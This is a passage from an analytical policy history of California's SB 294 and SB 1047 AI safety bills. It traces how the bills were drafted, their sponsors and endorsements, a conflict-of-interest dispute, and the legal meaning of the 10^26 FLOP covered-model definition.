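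His fourth aim was to keep AI from worsening economic inequality and job losses, and to spread its economic benefits widely. He called only for "additional steps", without naming a tax, training programme or agency. For each of the other aims, he proposed at least one mechanism that a drafter could start from.

The last aim was to create CalCompute, a state research cloud that would give researchers large amounts of computing power. Wiener proposed to build it on California's public universities and community colleges, and his office traced the idea to a Stanford proposal for a national research cloud. Academics, policymakers and industry experts "from large institutions" would work together to steer AI in responsible and secure directions. CalCompute responds more directly than the rest of the bill to the warning about a few powerful corporations, since much of the leading companies' advantage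 comes from being able to afford the chips. However, the text does not mention small companies as users.

### What Wiener left undecided

In his interview with TIME, Wiener listed three large questions he had not answered. One was how much computing power would bring a model under the rules. State lawmakers were to decide this, though the bill also allowed for an agency to set the figure through guidance. An agency can change a number faster than the Legislature can, which would help with a fast-moving technology, but companies would be less certain whether the law applied to them. Wiener later wrote 10^26 FLOP into the text of SB 1047.

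He had also not decided whether corporations or individual staff should be liable for failing to take precautions. "I don't want to prejudge that", he told TIME, adding that he wanted companies to have a real incentive to take safety seriously. A fine may change little inside a company worth billions. Personal liability could push engineers to raise concerns, or to leave for a state without the rule. SB 1047 later placed its safety duties on the developer of a model.

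Enforcement was the hardest of the three. Wiener said he did not think any agency could implement the bill "tomorrow", and that the state could not yet audit AI systems. He didn't know whether to enlarge an existing agency or create a new one, and he told TIME the decision would ultimately be Newsom's. SB 1047 later proposed a new Frontier Model Division in the California Department of Technology.

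The law firm Akin noticed another gap a month later. Its short client note, *California Senate Bill 294* (2023), mainly observes that Wiener had not defined "frontier". The note offers a definition from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, which covers models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. That definition would have fitted the framework badly, because Wiener's findings treat models already on the market as frontier models. Under it, a company could release a model exactly as capable as the best one available without being subject to the rules.

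### The press release and the bill

Reporters had a release from Wiener's office as well as the bill, and the two differ in ways that a drafter would notice.

| Subject | Press release | Text of SB 294 |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | "Strong liability" for damage from foreseeable safety risks | Liability for failing to take appropriate precautions, with details to follow |
| Testing | Labs would have to test their most advanced models rigorously | Labs might have to describe the tests they ran |
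| Users of CalCompute | Researchers and smaller developers | No mention of smaller developers |
| Information security | No mention | Protection against attackers, including foreign states |
| Economic effects | No mention | One of the five aims |

The wording on liability did the most to make the proposal sound settled. "Strong liability" is not a legal category, and a reader might take it for strict liability, under which a company is liable for the harm it causes however careful it was. But the bill's liability for failing to take "appropriate precautions" depends on fault, so a developer that had taken them would have a defence. Wiener had not decided who would be liable, so his office could hardly have known how strong the liability would be.

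Wiener's office also went further on scaling in the release, saying developers would have to explain under what conditions they thought adding unpredictable new capacities to a model would be dangerous. This is closer to the "limits" in METR's definition than anything in the bill, which might require a developer to analyse only whether its safeguards were adequate.

### First reactions

The release included three endorsements chosen by Wiener's office. Christiano said that companies could remove most of the risk and keep almost all of the benefit if they had clear policies for spotting dangerous capabilities early. His argument addresses the bill's central idea, but it depends on tests that METR itself described as immature. Grace welcomed "sensible and promising preparations" and argued that waiting for harm before regulating was unacceptably dangerous with advanced AI. Roy Bahat, who heads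 the investment firm Bloomberg Beta, was pleased that California was taking regulation seriously and wanted more public money for research "along with appropriate limits", but he did not comment on any particular provision.

A day after TIME called the bill "light on details", Werner (2023) used the same phrase in *California Bill Calls for AI Regulation and Proposed Research Cloud*, an article for BABL AI, a company that audits AI systems. He thought the bill could still have a huge impact because of the size of California's economy. The bill was vague enough that he also wondered whether CalCompute might be the partnership with Berkeley and Stanford that Newsom's executive order encouraged.

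Some reports were less precise than the bill. MeriTalk SLG, a trade publication for state and local government, repeated the release's promise of strong liability. Fox-Sowell, in *California lawmaker wants more transparency from generative AI*, treated "frontier systems" as another name for large language models, though she noted that the transparency standards would apply only above a certain amount of computing power. She also reported that some AI companies had lobbied against regulation in general, though not against Wiener's bill specifically, for fear that strict policy would stifle development.

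GovTech's *California Bill Could Create Agency to Regulate AI*, a reprint of the San Francisco Chronicle's article, compared SB 294 with Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill from the same session on bias in automated decisions, such as whether to give someone a loan or an apartment. SB 294 did not address bias. The article also described a bipartisan framework from U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, and noted that Washington had not yet produced any proposed laws.

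None of these reports quoted anyone who opposed SB 294. Companies may have seen little reason to criticize a text that imposed nothing on them, or may have preferred to raise objections privately with Wiener while he was still collecting comments.

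## Consultation, co-sponsors and the question of who wrote the bill

In September 2023 Wiener said he would work with "researchers, industry leaders, security experts, and labor leaders" to fill in the SB 294 framework. His office had by then named only one adviser, Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC). Most of what is known about the drafting comes from interviews that Wiener and one of his sponsors gave in 2024 and 2025, when the bill was already controversial and both men had reason to describe its preparation as open and orderly.

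| When | Who | What happened | Whose account |
|---|---|---|---|
| From early 2023 | Staff of AI companies and start-up founders, unnamed | They asked Wiener to discuss AI safety and met him at dinners and salons | Wiener, in 2025 |
| Before September 13, 2023 | ARC | It advised on SB 294 | Wiener's office, at the time |
| Before September 13, 2023 | Experts in industry and academia, unnamed | They advised on SB 294 | Wiener, at the time |
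| After September 13, 2023 | Venture capitalists and senior technology staff, unnamed | Wiener sent them a link to SB 294 | Wiener, in 2025 |
| After September 13, 2023 | The three future sponsors | Wiener asked them to help flesh out the bill | Nathan Calvin, a sponsor's lawyer, in 2024 |
| Before February 7, 2024 | People who later opposed SB 1047, unnamed | Wiener's team sent them a draft | Wiener, in 2025 |

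### How the idea reached Wiener

Wiener's fullest account is in Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener (2025), *Sen. Scott Wiener on California Senate Bill 53*, an interview for the legal-affairs site Lawfare. He said that people he respected, some of them AI company employees and others start-up founders, asked him to talk about AI safety. He went to dinners and salons where guests described what they were building and what worried them about it. They thought too much depended on voluntary pledges from the companies, and they wanted to explore a policy.

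In an earlier Lawfare interview (Frazier, Wiener and Patja 2024, *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047*), Wiener said he had started work a year and a half before, which would be around February 2023. His remark to Semafor about nearly a year of meetings before SB 1047 suggests they began that spring. The two estimates are close, so the conversations probably began when ChatGPT was a few months old and SB 294 was still a housing bill.

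Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported SB 1047, gave a stranger version in a post about the campaign after Newsom's veto. Someone had asked the author's former girlfriend to explain AI risk to a state senator, and she worked out her pitch in the car on the way to his office. A few months later she heard that the senator had taken her words to heart. The story is second-hand and undated, and the rest of the author's account comes from anonymous supporters of the bill. He also pointed to other influences, quoting a New York Times report that Wiener had attended salons with "young researchers, entrepreneurs, activists and amateur philosophers".

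The accounts differ on who was present. Wiener mentioned people from the industry, while the Times reported that activists and philosophers were there too. Critics later accused him of carrying a bill for a small movement of people who feared AI, so he had reason to emphasize the founders. But in all three accounts, he got the idea from people already worried about AI.

ARC's role is the best documented because Senator Wiener's office acknowledged it on the day the text came out, though the office did not say what ARC had suggested. The most likely sign of ARC's influence is the framework's treatment of responsible scaling. ARC does not appear in the press release for SB 1047 the following February.

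### What feedback the intent bill brought in

Wiener told Frazier and colleagues in 2025 that he had texted a link to SB 294 to people he expected to like it and people he expected to dislike it, including venture capitalists, and invited them to meet him. The response, he said, was so quiet that "you could hear a pin drop". He did not blame them, because they had companies to run and investments to make.

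He then sent a draft of SB 1047 to various people before introducing it. Some did not reply, and others told him that it looked reasonable. He said that some of the recipients, including some who had approved of the draft, ended up opposing the bill. He would not name them, so outsiders cannot check the claim or find out what they later objected to. Those who approved may have honestly changed their minds, or may have skimmed the draft and found its aims sensible without agreeing to every definition in it.

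This silence is hard to reconcile with the changes Wiener told Semafor he had made in response to feedback. Both can be true if the useful comments came from people he was already working with and few came from the wider public he was trying to reach. In that case, SB 294 widened the consultation less than he had hoped, although publishing it still gave outsiders a chance to comment.

Neither Wiener nor Calvin listed the changes. SB 1047 had several features that SB 294 lacked, such as rules on pricing and an advisory council on open-source AI. These may be among the changes, but comparing the texts doesn't show who asked for a particular change.

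President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, almost seven weeks after SB 294 came out. Wiener has said that SB 1047 draws heavily on the order, according to the copy of Wikipedia's article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Calvin also called the bill "similar in DNA" to the order.

It is unclear what came of the promised talks with labour leaders. None of the three sponsors was a union, and Wiener did not mention unions when he described the drafting to Lawfare. Labour organisations supported the bill by April 2024, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, but this does not show that they helped write it.

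### The three sponsors

When Senator Wiener's office announced SB 1047 in February 2024, it named the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California as sponsors. According to Calvin, Wiener had already published the intent bill, an outline of the legislation, when he approached all three for help finishing it. They would therefore have joined during the 21 weeks between the two texts, but neither side has given exact dates.

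**The Center for AI Safety Action Fund** is the lobbying affiliate of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit led by the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks. CAIS was known for a one-sentence statement in May 2023, signed by hundreds of researchers and executives, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. American tax law strictly limits how much a charity may lobby, but allows a separate affiliate to do much more.

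Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, and its main voice on the bill. He said in *Examining SB 1047, California's Proposed AI Legislation*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that CAIS set up the Action Fund partly because policymakers, including Wiener, kept contacting CAIS and it wanted an organisation that could work directly on policy.

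Calvin wanted a law because he thought commercial pressure was pushing companies to release models as fast as possible, and he didn't want testing to depend on their goodwill. He worried about an extremely capable model taking power from people, but said he thought more and more about people using models for biological attacks or severe attacks on infrastructure. He considered deepfakes, racial bias in government systems and the future of work important, but left them to other bills. He wanted a law passed in the 2024 session because the state would then need time to set up an office. He saw the bill as a moderate proposal that already contained many concessions.

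Encode Justice was a youth organisation that campaigned on AI. Its founder and president, Sneha Revanur, said at the launch that the bill would protect her generation and later ones from the risks of large AI systems. She welcomed the "youth input embedded in this landmark bill" but did not say which provisions that input had shaped. Astral Codex Ten described the group as started by teenagers and said it had grown over four years to about a thousand young people.

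Encode Justice's clearest contribution came later, in the campaign. Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, wrote that the group recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA to support the bill. Ball, who opposed the bill, thought most of these actors disliked AI and knew little about catastrophic risk. Still, they gave the bill more public reach than a group of AI researchers would have.

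Economic Security California Action is the state affiliate of Economic Security Project Action, a progressive group that works to increase the economic power of ordinary Americans. Its director, Teri Olle, objected that "a handful of corporate actors" dominated the market and that people with good ideas could not afford the computing power to pursue them.

Economic Security California Action's priorities are clear from its press release, *Landmark CA legislation would create 'public cloud' allowing equitable AI access* (2024). The headline and first sentence were about CalCompute, the public computing cluster, and the safety tests came later. When the Senate passed the bill in May, Economic Security California Action (2024) again praised CalCompute as a way to help researchers and start-ups without hundreds of millions of dollars to invest. It also said that legislators were moving towards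 "sector-wide" safety measures, although the bill's safety duties applied only to the developers of the largest models. Wiener later complained that supporters as well as opponents had described the bill as bigger than it was, and the "sector-wide" description looks like a mild example.

Astral Codex Ten credited Economic Security Project Action with the idea of CalCompute, and supposed that "someone made some kind of deal" to combine the group's wish list with that of the AI safety groups. The dates make this doubtful, because CalCompute was already in SB 294 before Economic Security Project Action had any announced role. Wiener's office also credited Stanford with the idea. Either people from the group were talking to Wiener before September 2023, which would contradict the order of events Calvin gave, or they joined because the bill already contained something they wanted.

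The pricing rules are more likely to have been the group's own contribution. They would have required developers and cloud companies to publish their prices and avoid unfair discrimination between customers. They were not in SB 294, they fit the group's concern with market power, and its launch release mentioned them. This is an inference from the group's concerns, and nobody involved has confirmed it.

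### Whether Dan Hendrycks wrote the first draft

In late 2024, Wikipedia's article on SB 1047 stated that Hendrycks had written the original draft. It cited an Ars Technica article of July 29, 2024, which Creative Collaboration's *From sci-fi to state law* (2024) reposted. By March 2026 the sentence was gone. The copy on Kris Yotam's wiki lists Wiener as the bill's author and cites the Ars Technica article only for the date of introduction. Wikipedia's editors remove sentences for many reasons, including weak citations, so the removal is not evidence that the claim was false.

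Ten days before the Ars Technica article, Pirate Wires (2024), a news and opinion site that had criticised the bill, published an article by Brandon Gorrell on Hendrycks's business interests. Gorrell made a similar claim, that the Action Fund had written the bill "in all but name". His main evidence was Calvin's podcast interview, but Calvin said in it that the sponsors had given technical advice and commented on the language, and that Wiener and his legislative director had made the final decisions.

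These two accounts differ partly because Calvin was explaining who had decided what went into the bill, while Gorrell was interested in who had supplied the words. A sponsor can write most of a bill's first draft without deciding what stays in it, because the bill's author can strike out anything he dislikes. Sponsors often supply text, so if the Action Fund wrote long passages of SB 1047, that would have been normal and compatible with what Calvin said. The summary at the top of the Pirate Wires article made the more cautious claim that the Action Fund "helped draft" the bill. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation whose podcast interviewed Calvin, introduced him as someone who had "helped shape" it.

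The evidence that Hendrycks personally helped draft the bill is thinner. He was clearly important to the campaign. He posted a long explanation of the bill's provisions soon after its introduction and testified for it in the Assembly on July 2. Semafor's *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts* (2024) called him one of the bill's chief backers. He may well have given technical advice, since he ran the parent organisation and had the expertise. But when Calvin and Wiener described in interviews how the bill came about, neither said that he had written a draft.

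Wiener published SB 294 before he approached the Action Fund about sponsoring a bill, if Calvin remembered correctly, and he later called that outline "largely consistent" with SB 1047. Anyone who wrote an "original draft" of the full bill that winter was therefore working from a plan that Wiener had already made public, although turning it into definitions and duties required many choices that the plan had left open.

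A web page set up to promote the bill, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, has whole sentences in common with the February press release, including the line about California as "a vibrant hub for artificial intelligence". The overlap is a sign that the office and the campaign worked closely together, at least on publicity. It does not show which side wrote the shared text first, and it isn't evidence about who wrote the bill.

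Most likely, the Action Fund's staff contributed substantially to the bill's language while Wiener's office kept control of it. There is too little evidence to state as fact that Hendrycks wrote the first draft himself. A dated draft with his name on it would settle that question.

### The Gray Swan charge

On July 16, 2024, Gray Swan AI, which sold tools for testing AI models and making them more secure, announced its public launch. Hendrycks was a co-founder and its chief strategy adviser. Three days later, the Pirate Wires article argued that he could profit from a market his allies were asking the state to create.

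By that summer the bill required developers to hire outside auditors. According to Pirate Wires, developers would need test results to show their auditors, and Gray Swan could sell the tools that produced them. Gray Swan might also gain influence over what counted as a good test, since regulators and customers would know that its co-founder had helped prepare the law. The company had already won a British government contract worth about £129,000. Hendrycks had testified for the bill two weeks before the company's public launch, when it was already operating.

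Hendrycks replied that the bill's audits would be like those of an accounting firm such as PwC, checking whether a company did what it said it would do, not whether its tests were good enough. He added that Gray Swan did not intend to offer audits under the bill and that, as an adviser, he was not involved in any such work. The article objected that an accountant needs figures from somewhere, and that Gray Swan's own website called Hendrycks a co-founder.

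In a formal response on July 25, Gray Swan (2024) wrote that it had no position on SB 1047, was not and would not be an auditing company, and would not design its products to satisfy the bill's auditing requirements. It said Hendrycks would give up his entire financial stake "to avoid even the appearance" of a conflict and stay on as an unpaid adviser. Fortune (2024) later reported that he had announced the divestment on X. Astral Codex Ten valued the equity at about $20 million, a figure that is hard to check for a young private company.

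The charge had some merit. A law that makes companies test their models will probably raise demand for testing tools, even if the firm selling them does no audits, so Hendrycks's reply about audits did not fully answer the charge. He could have avoided much of the trouble by disclosing the stake, or giving it up, before he testified. But the market would have been small at first, because only a handful of companies would have needed an audit. He also gave up the shares within days, which makes it hard to believe he backed the bill for the money.

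The dates further weaken the charge that the sponsors drafted the February bill to create work for auditors. As late as March 20, six weeks after introduction, the text required developers to conduct audits "as appropriate", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. It also directed the state to set up a way of accrediting outside firms to certify compliance, but did not require every developer to hire one. The requirement for an annual outside audit came later.

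Critics could also point to Hendrycks's role as safety adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which competed with other companies the bill would cover. He told TIME that he held no equity in xAI and took a salary of $1 a year to avoid conflicts of interest. The bill would have applied to xAI as it would to its rivals once xAI trained a large enough model.

### The complaint about start-ups and open-source developers

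Another complaint was that Wiener had listened mainly to people who already agreed with him. In the 2025 Lawfare interview, he was presented with the criticism that his team had been "too insular", had held "cloak and dagger type sessions" and had heard only one side of the safety debate. Ball's *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* made a related charge, portraying Wiener as defending the position of effective altruists. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers, and its donors have paid for much of the research on catastrophic risk from AI. According to Pirate Wires, one of its main funders, Open Philanthropy, had given CAIS about $10 million.

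Wiener called the accusations of secrecy "conspiracy theories" and said he had published an outline five months before introducing the bill, sent it to likely opponents and circulated a draft. According to Wiener, people ignored the bill for three months after its introduction, until a few large accounts on X attacked it. He then made major amendments, many of them for open-source developers. In August 2024 he told Frazier and colleagues that Anthropic and the code-hosting company GitHub were among those who had engaged in good faith.

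SB 294 was public, which is a good answer to the charge of secrecy. It is less convincing on whether Wiener heard from the right people. He could text the investors and executives whose numbers he had, but an open-source programmer without political contacts would have had to notice the printed bill. His list of intended partners in September mentioned industry leaders, but not start-ups or open-source developers as such. His office may have thought start-ups had little at stake because the safety duties would not apply to them. But many start-ups build on models that larger companies release openly, as Wiener acknowledged in 2024, so a rule that discouraged those releases would have affected them too.

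The bill's text also offers some evidence. SB 1047 required developers in some circumstances to be able to shut their models down. A company that has published its model cannot shut down copies on other people's computers, and Wiener later amended the bill to clarify that it would not have to. He also clarified that a developer would not be responsible for an open-source model after someone else had substantially retrained it. An open-source developer who read the draft carefully would probably have raised both problems in the first conversation. Perhaps none did read it, or perhaps Wiener's team heard the objections and thought the original wording already dealt with them.

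Wiener's office had considered open source, since the February bill included the advisory council to support its safe development. The council would have let open-source developers be heard after the bill became law, but they also needed someone to check the definitions before it was introduced.

### The endorsements at the launch

Senator Wiener's office announced SB 1047 with statements from its three sponsors and six outside supporters, grouped under headings. Each group addressed an objection the bill was likely to face.

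The release listed Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio first, as "Leading AI Scientists", describing them as the two most cited researchers in the field. Both had won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on machine learning. Their names were meant to show that the danger was more than science fiction. Hinton said that it was "critical that we have legislation with real teeth" and that California was a natural place to start. Bengio called the bill a practical way to ensure that powerful systems were tested, and a major step towards the requirements he had recommended to legislators.

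The founders' support was meant to show that the bill would not hurt small companies. Evan Conrad, founder of the San Francisco Compute Company, liked its support for start-ups and academic research. Eric Ries, author of *The Lean Startup* and co-founder of the AI company Answer.AI, wanted the largest laboratories to take basic precautions "without burdening the smaller companies". Two founders could not represent a whole industry, and both praised the bill's exemption for companies like theirs as much as its rules for others.

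The national security figures gave the bill an appeal beyond Wiener's party and city. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said the bill took up where Biden's executive order had left off. Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense for nuclear, chemical and biological programmes, focused on the theft of powerful models by America's adversaries and welcomed the bill's cybersecurity rules. That focus was shrewd, because people can worry about foreign spies stealing a model without believing that AI might escape human control.

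The office also cited a survey in which 70 percent of AI researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority and 73 percent expressed "substantial" or "extreme" concern about AI falling into the hands of dangerous groups. The survey showed widespread concern among researchers, but it included no question about a state law with a computing threshold. The announcement came on the day the federal standards agency launched a consortium on AI safety, and the office presented SB 1047 as a way to write the consortium's best practices into California law.

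The release had no statement from a union or from any company likely to train a model large enough to fall under the bill. None of the people who had endorsed SB 294 in September appeared in it. People with similar credentials later opposed the bill. According to Kris Yotam's wiki, they included Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, and Jeremy Howard, who had co-founded Answer.AI with Ries.

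## Which models the bill would cover

When Senator Wiener's office announced SB 1047, it promised that the bill's safety duties would apply only to a "handful of extremely large AI developers". That depended on the bill's definition of a covered model, an AI model whose developer owes those duties, which was about a hundred words long. SB 294 had left the computing threshold open.

### Five ways to draw the line

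The simplest rule is a fixed threshold in FLOP. A company can check before training whether a model would meet it, and nobody has to judge how capable or dangerous the model is. The drawback is that the threshold stays the same as developers learn to get more out of each operation, and only the Legislature can change it.

A dollar threshold directly addresses the worry about start-ups, since few of them can spend $100 million on one training run. Wiener added a dollar figure to the bill later in 2024, and Inside Global Tech, a law-firm blog, described its purpose as excluding models developed by small companies. But the statute then has to specify which price to use for computing power, because a company that owns its chips pays no rent on them. Falling prices also weaken the threshold, since the same money buys a more capable model every year.

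A capability test comes closest to measuring what legislators care about, because a model's ability to help someone make a weapon depends on what it can do, whatever it cost. But SB 1047's duties began before training, when there is no model to test. ITIF's *California's Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024), a critique from a technology-policy think tank, emphasized this problem and quoted researchers who acknowledged that they were unsure what even existing systems could do.

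A test based on company size is easy to check from a firm's accounts and would exempt small firms whatever they trained. Wiener left it out of SB 1047 but used it in SB 53 the following year, alongside a computing threshold. According to a California Assembly analysis, he raised the revenue figure for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million to answer opponents. A revenue test can miss a new laboratory that has billions of dollars from investors but almost no revenue.

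The last option is to let a regulator set the threshold and revise it. Biden's executive order on AI gave the Commerce Department that discretion. The version of SB 1047 that the Assembly passed in August 2024 would have let a state agency reset the threshold starting in 2027, so that the definition "shifts over time", as the law firm Morgan Lewis put it in *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024). But in early 2024 California had no agency ready to do this.

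### The February definition

Wiener combined a fixed number with a test of capability. In the text that the California Legislature printed on February 7, a model was covered if it met any one of three conditions, which the drafters arranged in two paragraphs:

- its developer trained it using computing power "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations in 2024";
- it "could reasonably be expected to have similar performance" on the benchmarks commonly used for the best foundation models;
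- it had "capability below the relevant threshold on a specific benchmark" but was "of otherwise similar general capability".

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks for comparing models. Under the second condition, the common benchmarks were to be "determined by industry best practices and relevant standard setting organizations". The third condition seems intended to stop a developer from training a model to do badly on one well-known test and then claiming that its performance was not similar.

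The phrase "integer or floating-point" closes another gap. Computers can do the arithmetic of training on whole numbers as well as decimals, so a rule that counted only decimals would have given companies a reason to switch to whole numbers.

The first condition covers any kind of AI. The February bill defined an AI model as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions, in wording very close to that of a 2020 federal statute. A weather model or a video generator would have counted if its developer used enough computation, even if it could not plausibly be used to make a weapon.

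The definition does not specify which operations count. A critique from another think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation's *California's Push to Regulate AI Goes Too Far*, took 10^26 to refer to the initial stage of training. But the bill also described fine-tuning as a form of training, so a company that used 9 × 10^25 operations in initial training and 2 × 10^25 in fine-tuning could not have been sure whether its model was covered. It is also unclear whether operations used in failed runs and experiments count.

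The definition includes no dollar figure or company size. The $100 million that Wiener's office mentioned was a prediction of what 10^26 operations would cost, and its release omitted the similar-performance test. The campaign's web page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, also included "other models with similar capabilities".

### The number

The 10^26 figure came from President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, which required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more computation than that. *California Dreamin'* (2024), a note by the law firm Foley, says the bill's threshold "mirrors" the order's. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, but Wiener's drafters had copied the number into the bill instead of referring to the order, so the revocation alone would not have changed California's definition. Wiener's office had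 described the order's future as "in doubt" when it announced the bill.

Wiener gave the California Senate Judiciary Committee his own reasons for the 10^26 FLOP threshold. He argued that a model's average performance rises predictably with the computation used to train it, though its performance on any single task is harder to predict. Tests suggested that existing models lacked hazardous capabilities but showed warning signs, so he considered it prudent to start testing once developers moved beyond that level. On this argument, the threshold marks the limit of the existing evidence, and a model just above it is not necessarily dangerous.

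Estimates differ on how far the threshold lay beyond existing models. Wiener told the committee that the largest models had used "only about 10^25 FLOP", which would put the threshold ten times higher. *A New Proposed AI Regulation in California* (Rinehart, 2024), by a critic at the American Enterprise Institute, gave 2.1 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and about 5 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini Ultra. The GPT-4 figure agrees with the estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training computation. On these figures, the threshold was about five times the computation used for GPT-4 but only twice that for Gemini Ultra, so the office's claim that a covered model would be "substantially more powerful" than anything in existence seems somewhat overstated for a model that only just crossed the threshold.

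The claim about cost holds up better. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, each dollar pays for 10^18 operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second needs 1,000 seconds to do that many, which implies a price of $3.60 per chip-hour. Chips in a large training run do not reach their full rated speed, and at half speed and the same hourly price, the run would cost $200 million. Foley also treated $100 million as the approximate cost of 10^26 operations, and the Foundation for American Innovation put the capital spending needed at hundreds of millions of dollars.

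No model was believed to have reached the bill's threshold when Wiener introduced it. Eric He (2024), in *As Congress stalls on AI regulation, sweeping California proposal would set benchmark*, an analysis for POLITICO, observed that regulating models that did not yet exist might soften the opposition, since no company would have to change a product it was already selling. He expected such models within about a year. In late May, the Foundation for American Innovation thought the largest models would reach the threshold "this year or next". Both predictions were about right. Developers seldom publish how much computation they use in training, but Epoch's 2025 estimates suggest that the first released model trained with more than 10^26 operations was probably Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, in February 2025.

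### The words "in 2024"

The two words at the end of the first condition can mean at least three things.

They could refer to when the developer trained the model. A model trained in 2025 would then not meet the first condition, however large it was. This reading makes little sense because the law could not have taken effect before January 1, 2025, and its main duties applied before training began. The count would have covered only models whose training began too early for those duties to apply.

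They could limit which operations count. A developer that started a training run in October 2024 and finished it in March 2025 would then count only the operations from the first three months. The grammar allows this reading, though it is hard to think of a reason for such a rule.

The reference to 2024 could also be read as setting a standard of performance. Training with 10^26 operations in 2024 would produce a certain level of ability, and the bill would cover any model that reached a similar level, regardless of when it was trained or how few operations it took. Supporters of the bill read the later versions this way. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that the reference was meant to let the bill handle improvements in algorithms.

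The drafters almost certainly intended this third meaning, but they expressed it poorly. In the February version, "in 2024" appeared only in the clause about counting operations, and the clause about similar performance did not specify what the performance should be similar to. Readers had to infer that the year applied to both clauses.

If a court chose the first meaning, the February text had a further problem, because it covered models with "similar" performance but not those with greater performance. A model trained in 2026 with ten times the computation, and far better than any from 2024, would not have counted under the computation threshold because of its date. Its developer could then have argued that its performance wasn't "similar" either. A court would probably have rejected that argument, since Wiener had included a clause asking for the act to be "liberally construed to effectuate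 its purposes", but the bill should have covered more powerful models explicitly.

A footnote about the March 20 version in the judiciary committee's analysis explains that, during earlier amendments, language "remained that was intended to be taken out", and that Wiener had agreed to remove "in 2024". By March 20 the drafters had moved the performance test into its own paragraph, with its own reference to 2024, so the year no longer had any purpose in the paragraph on counting operations. In February it still had one, and the drafters may well have included it deliberately, although the analysis is sometimes taken to show that the words were a mistake from the start. The April 16 version of SB 1047 has the year only in the performance test, which by then covered "similar or greater performance".

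### The dispute over similar performance

Wiener wanted the performance test because he thought a fixed number would go out of date. Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. Under a rule based on FLOP alone, a company could eventually build a model as capable as those that worried legislators in 2024 while staying below 10^26 FLOP. According to the judiciary committee, the goal was to keep covering models powerful enough to cause critical harms.

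But the same mechanism brings cheaper models under the law every year. If, for illustration, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved every year and the price of an operation stayed the same, the cost of training a model to that level would also halve every year.

| Year of training | Operations needed to match the 2024 standard | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10^26 | $100 million |
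| 2026 | 2.5 × 10^25 | $25 million |
| 2028 | 6.3 × 10^24 | $6.3 million |
| 2030 | 1.6 × 10^24 | $1.6 million |

On these assumptions, the bill would cover a well-funded start-up by 2028 and might cover a university laboratory by 2030. Cheaper chips would bring both dates forward. This is hard to reconcile with Wiener's open letter to the AI community. In a passage quoted on an opponent's page, *Block SB 1047*, he described his intention as letting start-ups innovate "unimpeded" while regulating only "large and well-resourced developers".

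Within days of the bill's introduction, Dean Ball argued that it applied to start-ups as well as large corporations, because it covered any model with the same performance, whatever its computing budget. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who thought the bill would do some good, quoted Ball in *On the Proposed California SB 1047* (2024) and replied that the definition clearly covered only frontier models. By his count, at most three existing models could plausibly qualify (GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and perhaps Claude), and no openly released model came close. He thought the companies that might have to worry later were Meta and the French developer Mistral, neither of which he considered a small start-up.

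Mowshowitz was right about February 2024, and Ball was right about which way the definition would move. But even Mowshowitz's list is awkward for Wiener's office. If GPT-4 might qualify at about a fifth of the computing threshold, the definition could already have covered a model on the market, and the release had given the impression that it covered none.

Rinehart expected a "cascading downward effect", in which small models that matched large ones on common tests would also be covered. He mentioned Microsoft's small language models and HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the most sensible ending for a short passage. The concern has some merit because such tests have a ceiling. A large model that scores 95 percent and a small one that scores 94 perform similarly on the test, although the large model may be able to do many things the small one can't. Mowshowitz answered that developers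 who trained their models to look good on benchmarks could stop doing so, which addresses deliberate gaming but not tests that have become too easy. The effect would not have been a true cascade, however, because the standard was a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations, and a small model that qualified did not become a new, lower standard for the next one.

Critics also complained that the definition was unclear. ITIF called the condition on "otherwise similar general capability" "largely unintelligible" because the bill defined neither the "relevant threshold" nor the "specific benchmark". POLITICO's analysis took the threshold to be the 10^26 operations, but the sentence in the bill seems to mean a test score. The judiciary committee, though friendly to the bill, also found that the definition "suffers from a lack of clarity" and asked who would decide which benchmarks were common. In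 February the answer was industry practice and standards bodies, but the federal standards agency was still asking for advice on how to write AI safety standards.

The standard would also have been hard to apply. If no developer finished training a model with more than 10^26 operations during 2024, a company in 2026 would have had to compare its planned model with one that had never existed, estimating the performance of both without being able to test either.

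A coalition of industry groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce told the committee that the thresholds would be obsolete within a year. It also argued that size was a poor guide to risk, because a small model built for a malicious purpose could be more dangerous than a large one built responsibly. The first objection is odd, since Wiener meant the performance test to keep the definition from becoming obsolete. The second is fair, but a law that tried to cover every small and potentially malicious model would have reached far more companies, including many the coalition wanted to protect.

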